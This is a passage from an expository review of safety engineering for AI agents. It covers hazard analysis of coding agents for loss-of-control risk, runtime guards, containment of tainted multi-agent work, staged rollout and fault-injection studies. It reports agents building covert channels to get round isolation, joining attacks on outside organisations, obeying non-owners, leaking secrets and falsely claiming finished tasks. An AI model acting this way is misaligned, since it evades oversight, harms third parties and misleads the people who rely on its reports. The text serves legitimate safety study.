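Kroll and colleagues return to the 737 MAX to show that a component's good record can mislead. Boeing argued to regulators that the new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about. A company makes a similar inference if it relies on a model's benchmark score when it connects the model to a payment service. However, this argument rests on past accidents, and Kroll and colleagues don't measure how often good scores have misled people about AI systems.

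### Coding agents inside an AI laboratory

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods of this kind to coding agents used internally by an invented AI company. The paper examines how people might lose the ability to limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company, reconstructed from public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, already had substantial protection, including automated monitoring, human review of code before it entered the shared codebase, and sandboxes for at least some agents.

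Carlucci and colleagues used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to look for gaps in the published plans, which produced about 50 items. The plans named no person or team to carry out four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model. A safety officer could authorise temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but the plans named nobody with the power to cut a deployment back. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so in public.

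An STPA analysis examined an oversight team's power to shut down a running agent. The command might come after the agent had already done harm, because the company's decision procedure was slow or the alert was delayed. One source cited in the analysis reports a delay of 30 minutes before human review. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, even if no component had broken.

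The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is used to find problems that build up from ordinary variation in people's work. It produced four patterns. In the first, the same pressures gradually loosen several safeguards at once, as staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything. In the second, the company upgrades the agent overnight but leaves its monitors tuned to the old model. In the third, the agent's code and tests may accumulate until reviewers judge its later work by them. In the fourth, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation without independently judging the code. The clerk who relies on the assistant's account of a bank change faces much the same risk.

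Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these plausible hazards occurs in practice, and they say that doing so would take operational data only the developers have. FRAM is supposed to describe work as people actually do it, but they had only descriptions of how it should be done. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it can't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They discarded two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The study draws its boundary around the company, so harm to the public appears only through the company's own losses.

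Carlucci and colleagues say their findings would not have emerged from analysis of the model alone. That is probably true of the finding that nobody had been assigned the power to pause a deployment, since no test of a model could reveal it. But they rejected FMEA and several other older engineering methods on methodological grounds without trying them on the same company, so it is unclear whether those methods would also have missed the findings. An engineer using FMEA might well have listed a late alert as one way for a monitor to fail.

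### Different analysts, different hazards

Two teams studying the accounts department could identify different hazards. A team that left the clerk out of its diagram would miss the false update to the records. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have found different hazards from the same documents, but argue that the method makes each judgement visible so that others can challenge it.

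More structure should help. Thomas designed the formal version of STPA's last step, described in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) recommends having several teams write requirements independently. Good agreement between the teams suggests that the requirements are valid, but it is weaker evidence if the teams share a blind spot, as they could if they all ask the same language model for ideas. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another instance of it to group them into 35 types, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered.

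Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. In some cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found the cause. These reports come from the method's developers, and the handbook gives no figures for the comparisons, which weakens otherwise impressive evidence. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better if nobody has time to act on it.

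Nobody seems to have a settled way to show that a list of unsafe interactions is complete. *Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, says developers should identify and manage unsafe interactions even when every component meets its requirements, but its entry under "Approaches for demonstration" is "To be determined".

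Agents make completeness harder, because STPA starts from a list of control actions. The assistant has a handful of tools, so its list is short. But a coding agent can run commands directly on a computer, and Carlucci and colleagues had to cover all of these commands with a single row, "Execute shell commands", which includes everything from listing the files in a folder to deleting them.

### Failure rates and enforcement

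STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. The accounts department might have 40 scenarios and only enough money to prevent five. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because estimates based on public documents would have looked more precise than they were. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who have its incident records.

Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing numbers would often be misleading. Combining failure probabilities assumes that failures are random, an assumption they say doesn't hold for software or people. They give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

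The battery shows that an estimate can be badly wrong, but a manager still has to decide what to fix first. The argument about randomness is also weaker for language models than for conventional software, because a model's output can vary from run to run. The department could give its assistant the same misleading email 1,000 times and count how often it accepts the new account. The count would apply only to that email in that context, but it would help the department decide whether the scenario deserves attention. Bloomfield and Rushby put hazard analysis at the centre of the work, but they also want to know how often a critical system will fail and how confident the engineers are in that figure. Some practitioners use scores as a compromise. In *STPA Guide*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger covers the Risk Priority Number, which traditionally multiplies ratings for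 how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect a failure is, though those ratings are usually matters of judgement too.

Finally, an analysis doesn't stop failures while the system is running. The rule about phoning the supplier fails if a hurried clerk takes the number from the latest email, because the thief will answer. Defenders reply that STPA is meant to produce constraints, which engineers must then build into the system. The records service could reject any new account number until a second employee had called the old phone number and recorded the answer. Where a rule can't be checked so simply, Bloomfield and Rushby would add a guard, a separate mechanism that checks the system's behaviour as it runs.

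## The case for monitoring and staged rollout

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard for failures that nobody has prevented. Even with an account check, a sandbox and a rule about phoning suppliers, the accounts department could pay a thief. Advocates of monitoring and staged rollout expect some failures like this, so they want engineers to notice them early and stop their effects from spreading. They also want each change to reach a few people first, so that a bad one does little harm.

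### A guard for an unconscious pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft then levelled its wings and pulled up automatically, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce safeguards that act while a system is running.

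The system that saved the pilot, Auto GCAS, combines a monitor with a fallback. The monitor predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the fallback flies the recovery.

Neither part depends on why the aircraft is diving. Engineers can therefore verify the guard without verifying the pilot, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that they needn't repeat the work when the main controller changes. This is attractive for language models, which a supplier may update without notice. However, Hobbs and colleagues intend the guard to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

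### Simple software behind complicated software

The best-known design for a runtime guard is the Simplex architecture, which came from the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. They can use the fast one safely as follows:

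1. The two programs run in separate partitions, so the fast one can't corrupt the slow one.
2. A small verified layer of software lets the fast program reorder the list, but not add, delete or alter items.
3. If the fast program doesn't finish within its promised time, the slow program sorts the list.
4. If it does finish, the verified layer goes through the list once to check the order. If anything is out of place, the slow program takes over.

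The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and the total time has a known limit. Sha notes that the fast program could even be a person.

Checking that a list is sorted is easy, but there may be no way to tell in time whether a command to an aircraft is correct. The monitor in Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the fallback can handle. If so, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight control software and a simpler second controller based on the control laws of the 747. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the simpler controller can keep it stable.

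Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same design for vehicles and robots that use large models. They say it separates capability from authority, because the model proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitored conditions hold. The fallback deliberately does less than the model, and might stop a car or make a drone hover.

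For the accounts assistant, the fallback could be to leave the invoice unpaid and pass it to a clerk. Choosing a fallback still takes some hazard analysis, because a state that looks safe may not be. Keeping the thrust reversers locked also looked safe, and they stayed locked on the Tupolev that crashed in Moscow.

Engineers don't always have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions within groups of F-16s, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

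### Acting while there is still time

A system can still be within all its limits when it is too late to prevent a failure. Suppose the car from the camera example is 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it. Its brakes can stop it in time only if it is travelling at 10 metres a second or less. At 15 metres a second, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 22.5 metres to stop. A monitor that triggered only on a collision, or even when the car came within a metre of the wall, would be too late to prevent the crash.

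The monitor also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to base the margin on how fast the system's state can change and the time between checks. If the car covers 2 metres between checks, it must start braking at least that much earlier. Working out which states the fallback can recover from is often the hard part, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also emphasises. The fallback takes over too late if engineers overestimate what it can recover from, and interrupts unnecessarily if they underestimate it.

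The same condition applies to any monitor:

detection time + response time < time from the fault to the harm

The car industry's safety standard defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). Texas Instruments (2024) tells engineers who use one of its chips to run checks often enough for the chip to reach a safe state within the interval. The interval can be uncertain, though, because carmakers usually rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

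Suppose a monitor checks the accounts department's payments every 10 minutes, and a clerk takes up to 20 minutes to act on an alert. Stopping a bad payment could then take 30 minutes. The alert will always come too late if the payment service sends money immediately, but holding every payment for an hour leaves the clerk at least half an hour to spare.

Acting earlier usually means more false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Many more false alarms are acceptable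 in lift doors, because people can usually take the stairs.

### Tracing what a bad output has reached

When several agents work together, others may read a bad output before a monitor flags it. Stopping only the agent that wrote it is then too late to contain the error, and stopping every agent wastes good work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to stop only the work the bad output has affected.

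Each computer in the system runs a trusted program that handles all the agents' messages, shared files and commands to devices. It records which agent read what. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the program assumes the agent used everything it received.

When an alert arrives, Airlock starts from the flagged output and traces forward through these records. It treats an agent's work as tainted if the agent has read anything tainted, and applies the same rule to anyone who reads that work. Airlock can respond in two ways.

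The default is full quarantine. Airlock pauses all tainted work, blocks its outgoing actions and holds everything it has produced.

The alternative is a minimum cut, which protects only certain outputs, such as commands to devices. Airlock maps the routes by which tainted work could reach a protected output. It gives each available switch a weight that roughly reflects how much healthy work the switch would stop, then looks for the set of switches with the lowest total weight that closes every route. Suppose a tainted assistant controls a lamp and also answers questions. Pausing the assistant might have a weight of 10, and withdrawing its permission to use the lamp a weight of 1, so Airlock would withdraw the permission. If the assistant could also ask another agent to turn on the lamp, Airlock would have to close that route too.

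A switch counts only if it can work in time:

current time + 50 ms for planning + delay at the site < earliest time of the harmful action

The default delay is 400 milliseconds, so Airlock doesn't rely on a switch to stop an action due within 450 milliseconds. Real delays can be longer. At the busiest site, the slowest 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or more. When time is short, Airlock therefore applies broader holds first, and lifts the unnecessary ones only after every site involved has confirmed that the cut is in force and sent its latest records. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action reaches a protected output after this confirmation if the alert identified the true source and no action can bypass the trusted programs.

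### A bad schedule in a smart home

In one smart-home test, a planner gave an assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant received a request every two seconds on average, and 30% of the requests operated a desk lamp. An independent automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule.

In the late-alert version, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 7 tainted lamp commands had typically gone out. Another 13 were still preventable, and the first of these was due 7.6 seconds later. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

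| Response to the alert | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output achieved nothing because the assistant had already read the schedule. Both versions of Airlock stopped the tainted lamp commands and left the automation running. But stopping the planner's team worked as well as full quarantine, so this test alone doesn't show that the tracing is worth the effort. Stronger evidence comes from 54 runs of other workflows. Airlock prevented all further harm in every run, while stopping the team did so in only 15 because bad data had already reached agents outside it.

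The minimum cut kept the assistant answering questions, but none of its answers after the late alert were correct. Zhan and colleagues had chosen not to protect answers, which might be acceptable for questions about lamps but dangerous for questions about medicines. The cut was more useful when language models prepared meeting rooms from a calendar with one corrupted booking. It let the assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine stopped it from answering any. Neither method let a wrong command or announcement through after the alert.

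In many of the workflows, the simpler quarantine worked nearly as well as the cut. The cut saved slightly more healthy work on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The cut was clearly better when tainted agents kept starting new tasks. It then saved all the healthy work at risk, while quarantine saved 54%.

### What Airlock depends on

Airlock needs an alert, and in most of the tests the researchers supplied one that named the true source. In 36 runs, the alert named only a later symptom, and Airlock always ranked that symptom as the most likely source and the true source second. In one workflow, a corrupted plan had reached several branches. Because Airlock started from the symptom, it missed the other branches and failed to contain the harm in any of the nine runs. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits,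 but a wrong entry in a schedule doesn't exceed either.

Airlock also assumes that agents have no channel outside the trusted programs, and that faulty agents don't adapt to evade it. Zhan and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident that shows how both assumptions could fail. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents that it meant to keep apart, but the agents used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. After someone halted the experiments and wiped the repository, newly started agents built another board within two days. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Detection time therefore has to include the time people need to understand an alert.

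Scale also limits Airlock. With 63 agents, the central record fell so far behind that Airlock couldn't confirm containment in any of 22 runs. It kept its holds in place and never falsely reported success, but tainted actions still got through in 21 of the runs.

Containing a failure doesn't repair its cause. If Airlock gave the assistant back its permission to use the lamp, the bad schedule would still be in the assistant's memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that learn from experience and finds little evidence on whether repairs remove everything that came from a bad memory.

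### Releasing a change in stages

Staged rollout limits how many people a bad change can affect before anyone notices. Suppose a software company runs the accounts assistant for 2,000 customers and wants to move to a new model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers record the model version, instructions, tool descriptions and settings together as one numbered release. They keep the old release running.
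2. They move 20 customers, or 1%, to the new release. They choose them at random, because volunteers might have unusually simple invoices.
3. They choose another 20 at random as a comparison group, which stays on the old release. Without this group, the engineers might blame the new model for a rise in errors that was really due to the end of the quarter.
4. Before starting, they write stopping rules. They might stop if the assistant pays any invoice twice, or if clerks correct 1 percentage point more payments than in the comparison group. Fixing the rules early makes it harder for a team that is eager to finish to explain away a bad result.
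5. If a measurement breaks a rule, software automatically sends new requests back to the old release. Nobody has to be awake to decide.
6. If all goes well, they widen the release to 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone, and keep measuring at each stage.

Each stage has to last long enough for slow failures to appear. The assistant that paid invoice 4471 twice did so a week after it changed how it wrote references, so a one-day trial would have missed the problem.

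Suppose each customer receives 50 invoices a day and the new release mishandles one in 100. Releasing it to everyone would cause 1,000 errors a day, while releasing it only to the first group would cause ten. Whether the company would notice those ten is a separate statistical question. The first group also takes the risk for everyone else, so the company could temporarily lower these customers' payment limit.

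Prompts, tools and configuration need the same monitoring and staged rollout as code, because any of them can change what the assistant does. CrowdStrike's flawed file, for example, was configuration. Changing one thing at a time is usually best, because if the model and the prompt change together, a comparison can't separate their effects. When a new model needs a new prompt, the two should be released together and, if necessary, rolled back together.

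Rollback can also be incomplete. The supplier may have retired the old model, or the new release may have saved notes that the old one misreads. Engineers can reduce these risks by finishing the rollout well before the retirement date and keeping stored data in a form that both releases can use.

### Mistakes that raise no alert

Monitoring depends on some sign of failure, and a fluent wrong answer may give none. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that monitors can't check every property, because some depend on hidden conditions or future events. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter that prevents collisions can't determine whether this is dangerous in the circumstances. Kim, Chen and colleagues would add separate monitors to assess what an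 action means, but when those monitors are language models, they can also hallucinate or be manipulated, and may even fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

The payment service would not raise an alarm if the system paid for printer paper that never arrived. If the old release makes the same mistake, comparing it with the new release won't reveal the mistake either.

The best reply is to compare the assistant's work with information it didn't produce. The company could check payments against the warehouse's delivery records and suppliers' monthly statements. Clerks could also redo a random sample of invoices from the original documents, without seeing the assistant's explanations. These checks may take weeks to find an error, which is soon enough to recover a duplicate payment from a regular supplier but probably too late to recover money from a thief.

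### Actions that cannot be undone

Rolling back a release restores the old software but doesn't reverse what the new software has done. Airlock's guarantee likewise doesn't cover actions that agents have already carried out. Some of these, such as switching on a lamp, are easy to reverse, but a customer who has read a confidential email can't be made to forget it.

One reply is to delay irreversible actions, which gives more time to detect failures. The payment service could hold the first payment to any changed account for three days and write to the supplier at its old address. The service would need the letter as well as the delay, because the letter would give the real supplier a chance to object. Few suppliers change banks in a given week, so the hold would affect few payments.

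Engineers can also require a person's approval for irreversible steps and let the agent do the rest alone, which keeps the requests few enough for the reviewer to read each one. This works only if the software can identify which steps are irreversible, which is easy for a payment tool but hard for a tool that runs any command on a computer. Engineers can sometimes make a step reversible instead, for example by moving deleted files to a folder that they empty a month later.

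After an action has happened, a compensating action may offset it. If the assistant pays a supplier twice, the company can ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the next invoice. Engineers should write and test these procedures before release, so that a malfunctioning assistant doesn't have to improvise them. But compensation often depends on the other party's cooperation. The company can ask its bank to recall a payment to a thief, but the thief may have emptied the account by then.

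## Do errors stop at the boundaries between agents?

Suppose the accounts department splits its assistant into three agents. One reads each invoice and summarises it, another checks the summary against the order, and a third sends the payment request. Each has its own machine and permissions. A supplier's invoice mentions in a footnote that half the printer paper will come later and shouldn't be paid for yet. The first agent misses the footnote, and its summary lists the full 1,840 euros as due.

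Advocates of isolation expect strict boundaries to contain an error like this, because the reader agent can't pay anyone and the checker is supposed to treat its summary as a claim to verify. Advocates of whole-system analysis expect the error to get through, because the reader agent is allowed to send summaries. Here the summary matches the order, so the checker approves it.

Researchers have begun to test these expectations by fault injection, which means putting a known error into a working team of agents and following what happens to it. Engineers once tested Kopetz's hardware in a similar way, by firing alpha particles at it.

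### Pipelines and critics

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three existing teams of agents. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence, with each agent building on the previous one's work. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and sends bad ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website by talking to each other.

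Each team ran once with GPT-5 and once with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Without faults, MetaGPT completed 99% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 89% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic managed 87% and 78.3%, and Camel 37.8% and 33%. To allow for these differences, Jia and colleagues scored each team only on the tasks it could do without a fault:

robustness = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it

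| Injected fault | MetaGPT (pipeline) | Table-Critic (critic loop) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | above 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent, whose work is then corrupted | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions from the user | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | above 93% | not tested |

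The pipeline mostly spread errors, while the critic loop contained many of them. MetaGPT did well on the last row because conventional code filters out duplicate and misdirected messages before an agent reads them. This filtering doesn't require understanding the messages' contents.

The wide range for misplaced trust comes from the difference between the two models. When Jia's team told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it, GPT-5 usually followed the instruction, and the system kept only 6.3% of its tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, which often didn't follow it, the system kept 70.6%. A better model therefore doesn't always stop errors better, at least when the fault is in its own instructions.

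Sharing information sometimes helped. MetaGPT's agents post their work to a common pool, so when a message was missing something important, later agents could look it up. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its tasks in these cases, while Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%. The pool helped much less against invented facts, where MetaGPT kept 45.3% of its tasks on GPT-5 and 23.3% on DeepSeek-V3.

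These results don't isolate the effect of team structure, because each team did a different job. Some of the faults also had little to do with boundaries between agents. One changed "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately" before any agent saw it, so no agent could have recovered the original request except by asking the user.

### A second route for the evidence

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving the same 100 tasks to three differently organised teams. The tasks included online shopping, office work and software repair, and each team ran on three different models.

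In the sequential team, a worker gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. The flat team adds one link to this chain, which takes the worker's evidence straight to the final agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the task to a worker and checks what comes back.

The researchers damaged 15,882 messages between agents by dropping them, delaying them past a deadline, cutting out part of their contents, altering their contents, or replacing them with old messages. The flat team still completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical team. Of the tasks they had completed when no messages were damaged, the sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97%, and the flat team failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

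One additional link mattered much more than the choice of model. In matched runs, switching to the flat team turned 19.3 to 27.0% of the failures into successes, while changing the model did so for only 0.2 to 4.5%.

However, the link helped only with faults that occurred after the worker had gathered its evidence. If the fault affected the request to the worker or a tool's reply, both routes carried the same gap, and the flat team's advantage was less than 0.7 percentage points. Lala and Harper's redundant computers have the same weakness when they share a power supply.

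The 3% figures probably overstate how often a user would have received a wrong answer. For many tasks, a run counted as a success only if the supporting evidence also arrived. One run with the right final answer counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message with three evidence fields missing.

That run also shows why some errors are hard to stop. The message was still readable, and nothing raised an alarm. Among 8,335 failures with full records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The rate was highest, at 76.2%, when part of a message was missing, as with the accounts department's incomplete summary. It was 26.3% when the contents had changed, and zero when the worker's evidence never arrived, because the next agent could detect that it had nothing to work with.

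The extra link hardly reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Because the link prevented many of the obvious failures, silent ones made up about half of those that remained.

An error can also pass between agents without causing the task to fail. In a smaller test, the flat team completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted wrong evidence, which a check of the final results alone would have missed.

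Zhou and colleagues then had the team check the evidence and fetch it again if something was missing or inconsistent. When only the first delivery was corrupt, this raised the sequential team's successes from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the same fault also corrupted the replacement, successes fell back to 0. Fetching the evidence again helped only if it came by a route that the fault hadn't reached.

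### A 17-fold amplification

A much-quoted figure seems to show that errors multiply in teams of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and compared each team with a single agent that had a similar computing budget. They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a team with a central coordinator amplifies them by a factor of 4.4.

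This doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figure is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work arises from failures of coordination. Kim and colleagues also give a more familiar measure:

amplification = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate

By this measure, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average and independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, a ratio of 1.18. The larger measure also had no statistically significant relationship with performance after the researchers controlled for other differences between teams, such as efficiency.

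The team with the worst figure is an odd example of errors spreading, because its agents worked alone and never exchanged messages. One agent's mistake could not mislead another, but it still went into the finished work because the final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. Isolating agents gives little protection if nothing checks their outputs when they are combined.

A coordinator can provide that check, though it uses some of the computing budget. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams with a coordinator scored 50.3% below single agents, and independent teams scored 70.0% below. On command-line tasks, coordinated teams scored 19.2% below single agents, while independent teams scored 1.7% above them.

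### Which structures contain errors?

The name of a team structure is a poor guide to how well the team withstands errors. Jen-tse Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made some agents give faulty answers in six systems. Hierarchical teams held up best, losing 5.5% of their performance, while the two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Zhou's hierarchical team was among the worst. But in Huang's teams, one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, whereas Zhou's supervisor relies on a single worker and a single route back.

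The more resilient teams tend to check their work a second time. Huang and colleagues added an inspector to review and correct messages, and let each agent challenge the others. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. Table-Critic's judge serves a similar purpose, as does the flat team's extra link when it carries undamaged evidence.

Language models may be better than simpler software at stopping errors from spreading between agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested teams in which some members behave arbitrarily, the Byzantine case from Kopetz's fault hypothesis. Teams of language models were more reliable than teams of traditional agents across various network layouts. A language model can sometimes detect that a correctly formatted message makes no sense, whereas a conventional program would usually accept it.

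More connections between agents give them more chances to correct an error, and also more chances to pick one up. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a condition for an error to grow in a team's early exchanges:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is how readily an agent takes up an error from another, and δ is the rate at which agents recover from errors. The matrix A records which agents are connected to which. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), measures how strongly those connections can feed an error back into the team.

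For five agents with two-way links, ρ(A) is 2 if four of them talk only to the fifth, a coordinator, and 4 if they all talk to each other. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, each step multiplies the amount of error by about 1 − δ + β × ρ(A), which is 0.9 in the first team and 1.1 in the second. The same mistake therefore dies out in the first team and grows in the second, although the agents are equally careful.

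The model's curves closely matched the measured growth of errors in several kinds of team, but the researchers had fitted its parameters to that data, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. In some teams the fitted recovery rate, δ, was close to zero. Agents in those teams almost never recovered from an error, so even slight susceptibility would have been enough for errors to grow.

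### Agents with email and a command line

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied failures in a less controlled setting than fault-injection experiments. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and persistent memory, and connected them to people and other agents through chat. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail.

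The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The agents had separate machines but shared chat channels, so these practices could spread through permitted communication. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to plant instructions by broadcasting them to the agents.

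Shapira and colleagues distinguish contingent failures, which better engineering could fix, from fundamental ones, which are basic to current agents. Many of their cases look contingent. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions. One agent disabled its entire email client to protect a secret, because nobody had set up a tool for deleting emails.

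The agents didn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to their owner, which is a better candidate for a fundamental failure. To show that it is fundamental, researchers would have to repair the surrounding software and see whether the failure persisted. The study contains one rough comparison of this kind. The agents rarely used their scheduling tools to work on their own, and the tools were faulty. After an upgrade partly fixed the tools, the agents still didn't work on their own without explicit instructions. The other individual cases show that failures can happen, but they can't show which failures would persist with better engineering.

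The distinction also matters less for containment than for predicting what future agents will do. Models may always be prone to reporting unfinished work as finished, but a conventional program that checks whether a file still exists would catch an agent's false claim to have deleted it.

### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

According to OpenAI's technical report, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were meant to be isolated, and OpenAI moved to contain them after concluding that they were probably responsible. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that should have been closed off from outside systems but were misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

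Advocates of isolation can reasonably say that isolation was incomplete in both incidents. On this view, the right response is to complete it, because the failure of a badly configured boundary is not evidence against a well-configured one. Advocates of whole-system analysis can reply that useful agents always have to share something, and that the injection experiments show how far an error can travel through ordinary messages.

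Neither the experiments nor the incidents show how often errors in real systems spread through permitted channels. Jia's and Zhou's teams put many of their faults directly into messages that agents were supposed to exchange, so their results show that these channels are enough to spread an error. The incidents happened in real systems, but people heard about them because a boundary had visibly failed. An error that spreads without such a failure is unlikely to be reported.

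Errors can pass through hidden channels. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an agent abandoned a line of work, but the server running the model kept some of its internal state. This leftover state changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the state removed every failure, which is convincing evidence that isolation had been incomplete.

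The same approach could separate the two readings for teams of agents. Researchers would inject an error into the system as built and count the additional failures. They would then close every route that the design doesn't declare, leave the permitted messages alone, and repeat the test:

share due to permitted channels = additional failures with undeclared routes closed / additional failures in the system as built

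Suppose the accounts team fails in 5 runs out of 100 without the error and 45 with it, so the error adds 40 failures. If 36 of those additional failures remain after the researchers close the undeclared routes, the permitted channels were enough to cause 90% of them, and stricter isolation would achieve little. If only 4 remain, weak isolation was the main problem. The researchers need to run each version of the system without the error too, because closing a route may also break something useful. They should also try correcting the permitted messages while leaving the undeclared routes open, in case the error can travel by either.

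None of the experiments described here reports this ratio, but some of the tools for measuring it exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that injects faults into messages between agents, calls to models and calls to tools, and keeps matching records of the normal and faulty runs. Users have to compare the records themselves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests injecting faults where one agent delegates work to another, and using STPA to choose the injection points.

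Working backwards from a real failure is harder, because nobody knows in advance where the error began. Chen and colleagues argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need to trace how information changes role as it moves through a system. Ordinary logs often don't record enough to do this. Shah and Kathrotia cite one set of logs from teams of agents that had failed, in which the best of three early methods found the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

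## Do backups and monitors fail on the same inputs?

The accounts department could send every invoice to a second model and pay only when both models request the same payment. This helps only if the second model correctly handles the invoices that the first gets wrong.

Spare computers work well against hardware that wears out. Lala and Harper wanted redundant channels to fail independently, which is a reasonable assumption for a cracked solder joint, because a crack in one computer doesn't affect the others. But every copy of a program contains the same dormant mistakes. If an input triggers one of them and makes the primary fail, a backup running the same program on the same input fails too.

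### Two backups that ran the same software

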